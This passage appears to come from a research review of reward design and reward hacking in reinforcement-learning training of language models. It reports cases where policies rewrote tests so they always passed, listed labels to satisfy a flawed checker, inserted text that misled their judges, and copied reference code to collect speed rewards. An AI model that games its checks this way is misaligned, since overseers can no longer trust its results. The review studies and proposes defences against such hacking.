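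Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, as the reward. The other half used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each condition had five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main comparison (fixed the analysis before seeing the data) and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest drop that would count as harmless.

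The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. But when Zhang used the larger test sets to score 292 held-out tasks, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The gap also stayed within the margin in two other model families.

The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and their share didn't grow in a longer run of 800 steps either. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. In most groups, the flawed tests also didn't favour wrong programs over right ones, because right and wrong programs that passed got the same advantage. The update favoured wrong code alone only when every passing program was wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups where at least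 one program passed.

These results don't show that weak tests are harmless in general. Both conditions improved by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks, which left little room for the better tests to make a difference. The data cannot rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that improvement. On the 47 held-out tasks with leaky original tests, training on the better tests gave scores 1.6 points higher, but Zhang found this in a post hoc analysis, and it did not clearly replicate in the other model families. A larger model might also find wrong programs that a model with 1.5 billion parameters cannot, as the stronger of Rajan's two attackers did.

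Zhang's study also gives developers a way to find the weak suites before training, using little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded what share of the passing programs failed the larger tests. This share predicted which tasks would produce false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of the false positives.

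### Checks that a policy can pass without doing the task

Some checkers test a stand-in for what the designer wants, which can let one shortcut work on every task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using the logic benchmark whose checker accepts lists of labels. The benchmark describes some trains and asks for a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", but the checker also accepts a list stating that train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound.

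To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues wrote a second checker that renames every train and car before applying the answer. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it uses the old names. They then trained two copies of one base model with the published method for Olmo 3, an open model, and changed only the checker. With the original checker, the training reward and the renaming checker's score diverged steadily from partway through training. Gupta and Joshi report that the gap began at about step 250 and reached 3.5 out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero, so a better program fixed the problem without a language-model judge.

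Helff and colleagues also found the shortcut in OpenAI's released GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, whose training included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. These models differ in many other ways, so the training experiment is much better evidence about the cause. The shortcut became more common with longer reasoning. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

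Some of the lists were written as rules but named specific cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut, but the instruction to write a rule could explain it just as well.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asks a policy to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number using each of a few given numbers once. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It earns a reward when the test passes, plus a small reward for formatting. The experiment keeps the scorer fixed and varies the policy.

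Two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. All the solutions passed the test, but 1.2% did so by cheating. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% and became worse at solving the puzzle honestly. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning but almost never cheated. Smaller models mostly did not learn to cheat at 1.2%, but many did when cheating made up 5% or more of a smaller set of examples.

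This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding about initial frequency, since fine-tuning on a few cheating examples makes a policy more likely to try the trick. The examples also influenced how the policy cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test so that it always passed, one of the methods in o4-mini's solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the target to whatever number its expression produced. Khalifa and colleagues had used the flawed test to select the examples as well as to reward the policy, so it let cheating through at both stages. Gupta and Joshi report that selecting examples by whether they really solved the puzzle removes the inherited cheating.

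### Gains from random rewards

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This casts doubt on the usual assumption in comparisons of scorers that a policy improves because of the information in its rewards. A random scorer has a J of zero, so the theory predicts that the policy will drift in no particular direction. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the effect largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

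Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which the simple theory leaves out. Clipping typically takes effect once an update has changed a token's probability by about 20%. A token with a probability of 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be above 100%, but it can reach the lower one, where clipping stops it from falling further. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, but for likely tokens clipping limits only the downward pushes, so the policy does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and they argue that the training amplified this useful habit.

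Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues argue instead that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and that the gains depend on how strong the model is before training. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the three studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

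The dispute affects much of the evidence on scorers, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Memorised problems don't by themselves favour one scorer over another, because every run starts from the same model. But if random rewards can add 21 points, a rise from 41 to 55 doesn't show how much the policy learned from its scorer. A gap of two or three points between scorers might partly reflect how well each run brought out what the model already knew. This concern applies most directly to *TinyV*'s results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also applies to some extent to the results of Huang and colleagues, who used a related model and included MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME among their benchmarks.

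The evidence for the large failures is stronger. Egashira and colleagues generated new problems for every step, used two model families, and saw accuracy fall almost to zero. Helff and colleagues compared two checkers' scores for the same answers, and memorising the benchmark would not make those scores diverge. For the smaller differences, Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a run with random rewards and testing on benchmarks newer than the model.

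## Training experiments on open-ended tasks

A program cannot determine whether a story is good or whether medical advice is clear, complete and safe. Researchers who train a policy on such tasks use a language model as the scorer and usually need another to supply the reference reward. The second model can also be wrong, sometimes in the same way as the first, so these experiments are harder to interpret than those on arithmetic or code.

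### Rubrics compared with a single grade

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether using a rubric works better than just asking a judge for a grade. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge gave each response a single grade from 1 to 10. Another version used explicit aggregation, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding named pitfalls. A third used implicit aggregation, in which the judge saw the rubric and gave a single grade.

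One of their rubrics shows how fixed weights can score a response with the wrong dose above one with the right dose. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends only about 150, for safety. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommended 500 units but met every other criterion would score 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. A response that showed the calculation and recommended 150 units, but included nothing else, would score at most 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68. A judge that gives one overall grade can score the first response lower because its dose is wrong.

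Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with the single grade without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the rubric's contribution from that of the reference answer. The judge gave one overall grade in every row:

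| What the judge received besides the prompt and response | Policy's score on 1,000 held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4 points. The importance labels seem to matter little, since a rubric without them did slightly better than the full version (38.8% against 37.2%). Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

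However, gpt-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would also have scored higher on the benchmark. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because the correct options are known, but it is much smaller.

### Small judges that imitate a larger one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used separate models for training and evaluation. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, treating its grades as a proxy for true quality. It graded about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those grades. They trained direct judges to output only the grade. They trained reasoning judges first to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning,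 and then to match its grades through reinforcement learning.

The team next used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user requests, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge supplied the reference reward on 1,000 held-out prompts. A run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on eight nodes of eight A100 GPUs each, four nodes for training the policy and four for running the judge.

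Every policy trained with a direct judge eventually hacked it. The training reward approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's grades rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model, they found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the judge about the quality of its response. The gold judge gave such responses high grades even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to counter this.

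The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. It preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5.

A reference reward can expose hacking only if the reference grader rejects what the training judge accepts. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses, in which case a policy that fooled one would tend to fool the other. The variants that Liu and colleagues tried fit this explanation:

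| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's grades for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Marked hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the next row on average |
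| Reasoning, 8B, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Rise to a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rise to a high level |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on fixed responses, multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It predicted training results poorly. The direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still hacked it.

Liu and colleagues also tried judges that pick the better of two responses. Training took roughly six times as long, because eight responses make 28 pairs to compare. The policy trained with a reasoning judge of this type came close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of Arena-Hard, again helped by misleading text.

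In mathematics, Huang and colleagues had seen a policy exploit a reasoning judge but not a direct one. Neither design therefore reliably prevents exploitation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people found the problem by reading the responses.

### Judges that misread the rubric

A policy's rubric score can rise without its responses getting better, either because the judge credits criteria that the responses don't meet or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured the two problems separately.

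Different judges applied the same rubric to the same responses so that misreadings could be found. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training judges were gpt-4o-mini (weak) and gpt-oss-120b (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and the strong judge 92.1%. The weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of all the medical criteria and wrongly failed 6.8%, so the share of unmet criteria that it passed was higher than 10.3%.

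Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint. They then computed how much of this new credit the panel unanimously rejected:

```
exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject
                    / weight of all new credits
```

With the weak medical judge, the share of the policy's newly gained marks that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. Some new marks will come from a judge marking similar responses inconsistently, so the rise is more informative than the level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak medical judge.

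HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. In roughly a third of the 53,447 cases, the judge passed a criterion that the response met only in part. In another third, it gave credit for something the response implied but never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or text that matched only the general topic.

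Few developers can afford three leading models to mark every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample responses, and then compute how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

```
gap = average per token of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]
```

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the training reward was still rising near the end of the run, after the panel's reward had peaked.

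A panel can detect wrong marks, but it doesn't isolate the feature of a response that caused them. Wang and colleagues could do this with their planted biases. They trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task with one of four features earning a bonus of 0.5. The table gives the step at which hacking began:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
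| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | No hacking |

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in timing by how strongly each feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good response contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. The ratios for self-praise were 0.53 and 0.57, so it was more common in poor responses, and the policy took over 450 steps to exploit it. For the three runs in which hacking began by step 116, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trick spreads more easily if it tends to accompany right answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't find the bonus in the other two runs because the features were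 rare in those tasks.

The planted biases also did lasting damage. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues then gave the training logs to a language-model agent, without telling it about the bonus. The agent found the hacking in all six runs by comparing early responses with late ones, and dated it to within 16 steps in five runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs, probably because a single self-praising or formulaic response does not look suspicious.

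### Rubrics that leave out what matters

An accurate judge does not help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

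On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's responses were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). The rubrics largely explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became longer and contained more false claims.

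The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might be wrong or bloated. The bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness, since a response can make up for a dangerous dose by covering everything else.

A stronger judge still reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Language models produced these figures and no doctors compared the responses, so the preference for the original model could partly reflect the panel's biases, although judges don't usually favour shorter answers. The continued rise on HealthBench under the strong judge isn't conclusive either, because 76% of that benchmark's weight also rewards including content.

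### Hiding criteria and repairing rubrics

Since a rubric stays the same throughout training, a shortcut that satisfies one of its criteria is rewarded at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make that reward less reliable by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward calculation at each step. Responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge marks every criterion anyway, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

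Hiding criteria doesn't make a shortcut less profitable on average compared with honest improvement. Let f be the share of criteria removed, w_k the weight of criterion k, and d_k the amount by which a response's mark on it exceeds the group's average. If each criterion is removed independently, the response's lead over the group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

```
mean     = (1 − f)·Σ w_k·d_k
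variance = f·(1 − f)·Σ (w_k·d_k)²
```

Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points on the full rubric, one from a single criterion and the other from 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The reward for relying on one criterion is therefore noisier, so the policy may learn to do so more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

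They trained Qwen3 models with gpt-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, for the reference reward. These are the reference scores for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
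| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. A developer who could stop at the peak would gain far more by doing so than by using dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is more useful when a developer can't reliably find the peak.

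Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, removing each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed them together, which further improved the reference score in both subjects and at all three model sizes. An existing method that shifts weight towards the criteria that best separate the responses scored lower than making no change (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine). Yang and colleagues suggest that this method may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

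Dropout cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find missing criteria before training begins. A language model writes a deliberately bad response that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. In one example, the rubric checks that a response names Paris as the capital of France, and the bad response names Paris but places it in Asia. A third model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad response now fails and a reviewer approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

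The repaired rubrics were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better of two responses, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacking model just described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with each of five kinds of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, they raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next-best rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, the two best kinds of rubric were 0.3 points apart. The advantage held after adjustments for length and style, which the team calls indirect evidence of less hacking. This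 evidence is weak because GPT-4.1 graded all these tests, and Liu and colleagues' policy had fooled that model.

### Scorers that learn from a limited supply of expert feedback

A developer may have a trustworthy expert who can't grade all of the hundreds of thousands of responses that a training run produces. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to make better use of limited expert feedback. They used a stronger language model as the expert instead of a person. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

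For comparison, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's grades. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the grades by 39 and 18 points out of 100. They then replaced the expert with an inexpensive proxy scorer, built from the same model as the policy, and measured how much of this improvement the policy achieved.

| Proxy scorer | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
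| The small model with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| The same, with a rubric based on expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| The small model fine-tuned on the expert's written gradings | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

In the fine-tuned version, the proxy received new expert grades for the policy's current responses every few hundred steps. Rubrics helped much less. Rewriting them after the first update brought little further gain, and for the research plans they did no better than the original prompt.

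The expert's written feedback mattered more than the scores. A proxy fine-tuned on scores alone became exploitable within 200 steps of every update. Given the same number of gradings, a proxy that learned only from the written feedback did as well as one that learned from both. This is useful because human experts may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to grade it consistently out of 100.

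Liu and colleagues' results suggest caution about the figures of 100%. Their reasoning judges had also learned from a stronger model's written gradings, and the policy ended up deceiving both the judges and the stronger model. Ye and Benton's measure counts anything that raises the expert model's grade, even if a human reader would not think the stories or plans had improved. Ye and Benton also ran only one or two seeds per method.

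### Choosing or writing a scorer for each request

Open-ended training data often includes requests that code can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture worked better than either alone.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of scorer. For each request, an agent running on GPT-5 picks a scorer from a library. If none is suitable, the agent writes a program or downloads a published reward model and adds it to the library. It writes answer matchers for mathematics, runs tests for code, can measure a translation's overlap with a reference translation, and relies on reward models for chat.

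With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, this system raised the average score across all tasks from 37.8 to 41.7, compared with 39.9 when GPT-5 graded everything. It also used about 80% fewer GPT-5 tokens. The largest gain was in grade-school mathematics, from 60.5% to 73.6%. However, a hand-picked set of scorers, which also included answer matching, lowered the same policy's mathematics score to 42.4%. Such a large difference between similar rewards suggests that the result depends heavily on details of the programs, or on chance.

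Training with the selected scorers lowered the policy's general chat score from 69.0 to 67.0, while training with GPT-5 as the judge raised it to 71.3. GPT-5 also graded the chat test, which favours a policy trained on its grades. Programs such as PAJAMA's can imitate some of a judge's preferences on fixed responses, but Feng and colleagues' agent still had to use a language model for conversation.

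## Training experiments that use discounted future rewards

In most of the training experiments so far, the policy gave one response and received one reward. Experiments with several turns also require choosing how to score the intermediate turns and how much of a later reward to pass back to an earlier turn.

### Writing GPU code over several turns

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task supplies an operation written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and asks for a faster version in CUDA. After each turn, the environment compiles and runs the kernel and returns an error message or the measured speed, and the policy tries again. The scorer is entirely programmatic:

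```
S = 0.3 + T_PyTorch / T_kernel   if the kernel is correct
S = 0                            otherwise
```

T is the running time, so the second term is the speedup. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on random inputs. A correct kernel that runs at half PyTorch's speed scores 0.8, and one that runs 1.2 times as fast scores 1.5. The turn scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.5 in the earlier examples could come from an incorrect kernel, a slow one and a fast one.

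The team chose the correctness bonus of 0.3 by experiment. With a bonus of 1.0, the policy produced correct but slow kernels. With no bonus, the reward stopped rising early. When kernels were also rewarded just for compiling, the policy produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

Each turn's reward is its return, the discounted sum of scores, with γ = 0.4. Baronio and colleagues had first considered two simpler rules. Paying each turn only its own score gave nothing to a poor early kernel that led to a good one. Paying every turn the best score in the rollout ignored what each turn had contributed. They also tested a version that replaces the sum with a maximum:

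```
R_t = the largest of r_t, γ·r_(t+1), γ²·r_(t+2), …
```

A rollout from a blog post about the project shows how the rules differ. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin-32B*, describe five attempts at a normalization task. The first kernel ran at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed and the second at 4.27 times. The third had an error in its logic, the fourth attempt failed because the policy's reasoning ran too long, and the fifth kernel reached 9.61 times. The four rules would give these turns the following returns:

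| Turn | Score | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Maximum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Maximum, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.98 | 1.83 | 8.62 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 5.20 | 4.57 | 9.64 | 5.07 |
| 3 (wrong output) | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 6.34 | 6.34 |
| 4 (reasoning too long) | 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 7.93 | 7.93 |
| 5 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 |

The third turn deserves some credit because it introduced the method that first worked in the fifth. The fourth turn contributed nothing, yet it gets more than twice as much credit as the third under every rule with γ = 0.4, because it came just before the best kernel. This happens even though the program measures each kernel almost exactly, because discounting assigns credit by distance in time.

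In tests with up to eight turns per rollout, the policy trained on the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most from additional turns, although its first attempts were worse than those of the other policies. With fewer turns, the policy trained on the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better. The result surprised the team because a user wants one fast kernel, and the maximum seems closer to that goal.

The way the trainer computes advantages may explain part of this result. Each task has 16 rollouts of four turns, and the trainer compares all 64 returns with a single average. This puts late turns at a disadvantage under the sum. If every kernel in a rollout gets the same score, the first turn's return is 1.62 times the last turn's at γ = 0.4 and 2.95 times at γ = 0.8. The maximum avoids this because equal scores give equal returns on every turn. This difference would favour a low γ for the sum and allow a higher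 one for the maximum, but no run tested the explanation by giving each turn number its own baseline.

The main results come from 100 tasks not used in training, with 16 eight-turn rollouts per task. The starting model was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model.

| | Before training | Single-turn training | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one correct kernel | 56% | 82% | 82% |
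| Tasks with a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch | 23% | 43% | 43% |
| Tasks with a kernel at least 1.5 times as fast | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Mean speedup of the best kernel | 0.53x | 0.85x | 1.10x |

Multi-turn training made the best kernels faster, but the model didn't solve more tasks. The rise in mean speedup could come from just a few tasks. A mean rise of 0.25 over 100 tasks is a total of 25, and three tasks that went from matching PyTorch to a speedup like the 9.61 above would account for all of it.

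The multi-turn policy did learn to use feedback. With 16 rollouts of eight turns per task, it led the single-turn policy by 1.10x to 0.85x. When both policies produced the same number of kernels as 128 separate first attempts, the single-turn policy was slightly ahead, at 0.70x to 0.65x.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of discounted rewards, because the multi-turn policy was also trained to read error messages and produced 64 responses per task in each training step, compared with 16 for the single-turn policy.

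### Cheating on the kernel tasks

The first experiments used a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, which often cheated. Its simplest trick was to copy the PyTorch code. The copy is correct and runs at PyTorch's speed, so it earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 points. A kernel written without cheating must be as fast as PyTorch to earn that much, and even the final trained model did this on only 43% of the test tasks. The small model also wrapped broken kernels in error-handling code that fell back on PyTorch, or defined its answer as an extension of the reference program.

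Baronio and colleagues responded by adding rules that give a response zero if it uses PyTorch's neural-network functions or contains the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`, which the tricks relied on. These rules are crude and also reject legitimate code that contains one of the words. But a policy can easily avoid three words, just as the policies in Egashira and colleagues' experiment learned to avoid a formula marker that the checker rejected.

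They also switched to the larger model, which cheated less blatantly. On tasks that combine several operations, it rewrote the easy ones in CUDA and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The ban on PyTorch functions also prevented this. The benchmark's test program had a fault too. It ran the reference first, so the tested kernel could receive the same block of memory with the correct answers still in it, and a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. Running the tested kernel first fixed the problem.

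The team attributes the small model's cheating to its lack of skill. If every honest attempt in a group fails, a cheating response is the only one with a positive advantage, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that advantage large. Discounted returns add to the problem by also rewarding the turns before the cheat. With γ = 0.4, a copied kernel on the last turn gives the previous turn 0.52 points, whereas an honest failure followed by another failure gets nothing.

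Long training caused a separate failure in which the policy produced repetitive nonsense, first on the last turn of a rollout and then on earlier turns. About 15 steps before this began, the policy had replaced the usual "Okay," at the start of its reasoning with phrases like "Okay Amigos". A Kullback–Leibler penalty slowed learning but did not prevent the collapse. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the algorithm averages over tokens delayed the collapse until about step 100.

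### Search agents with rewards at the end or on each turn

Wei and colleagues varied the placement of rewards while keeping the task fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in two turns. In the first, the model sends one query to a Wikipedia search engine, and in the second it answers. Programs compute all the rewards. A correctly formed search earns 0.2, plus another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The final turn earns 1.0 for an exact match and smaller amounts for including an accepted answer and for correct formatting.

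Their per-turn method, MT-GRPO, differs from an ordinary discounted return because it converts rewards to advantages first and adds them up afterwards. For turn k of K, the advantage is

```
A_k = A_k(turn) + α·A_(k+1)(turn) + … + α^(K−k)·A(final)
```

where A(turn) compares a turn's own reward with the group's rewards on that turn, A(final) does the same for the final result, and α plays the part of γ. With two turns, the search gets its own advantage plus α times the answer's, and the answer gets only its own.

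A simplified group of four shows what this changes. Suppose that finding the answer earns 0.5 and stating it correctly earns 1, and that the four rollouts cover every combination:

| Rollout | Merged total | Answer turn's advantage, merged | Answer turn's advantage, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good search, right answer | 1.5 | +1.34 | +1 |
| Good search, wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Poor search, right answer | 1.0 | +0.45 | +1 |
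| Poor search, wrong answer | 0 | −1.34 | −1 |

Merged rewards penalise a wrong answer after a good search only a third as much as a wrong answer after a poor search, although the answering turn failed both times. The per-turn method gives both the same penalty.

The table below converts the average rewards on held-out questions into percentages.

| Reward placement | Search worked | Answer in the results | Exact match |
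|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 19% | 5% |
| Final reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Merged into one total | 100% | 74% | 33% |
| Per turn | 100% | 79% | 50% |

The policy trained only on the final reward stopped searching and performed worse than the untrained model. It even lost most of its points for formatting, so its training had collapsed altogether. This result shows a risk of sparse rewards, but it is weak evidence about the value of good credit assignment, because that run also had no reward for searching.

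The merged and per-turn runs used the same rewards, so they make a fairer comparison. Their searches were almost equally successful, so most of the 17-point difference must have arisen in the answering turn, where the merged total adds noise from the search. However, MT-GRPO also scales the search and answer rewards separately, which changes their relative weight as well as where they are applied. The paper also doesn't state the value of α, so readers can't tell from it whether discounting itself made any difference.

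### A judge that scores each search

For rollouts with more searches, Wei and colleagues used PPO, which avoids MT-GRPO's extra rollouts. Here the judge, gpt-oss-120b, scores every turn before the last. It reads the question, the whole rollout and the true answer, and follows a short list of instructions:

- add 0.1 if the turn has the required format, and subtract 0.2 if it doesn't;
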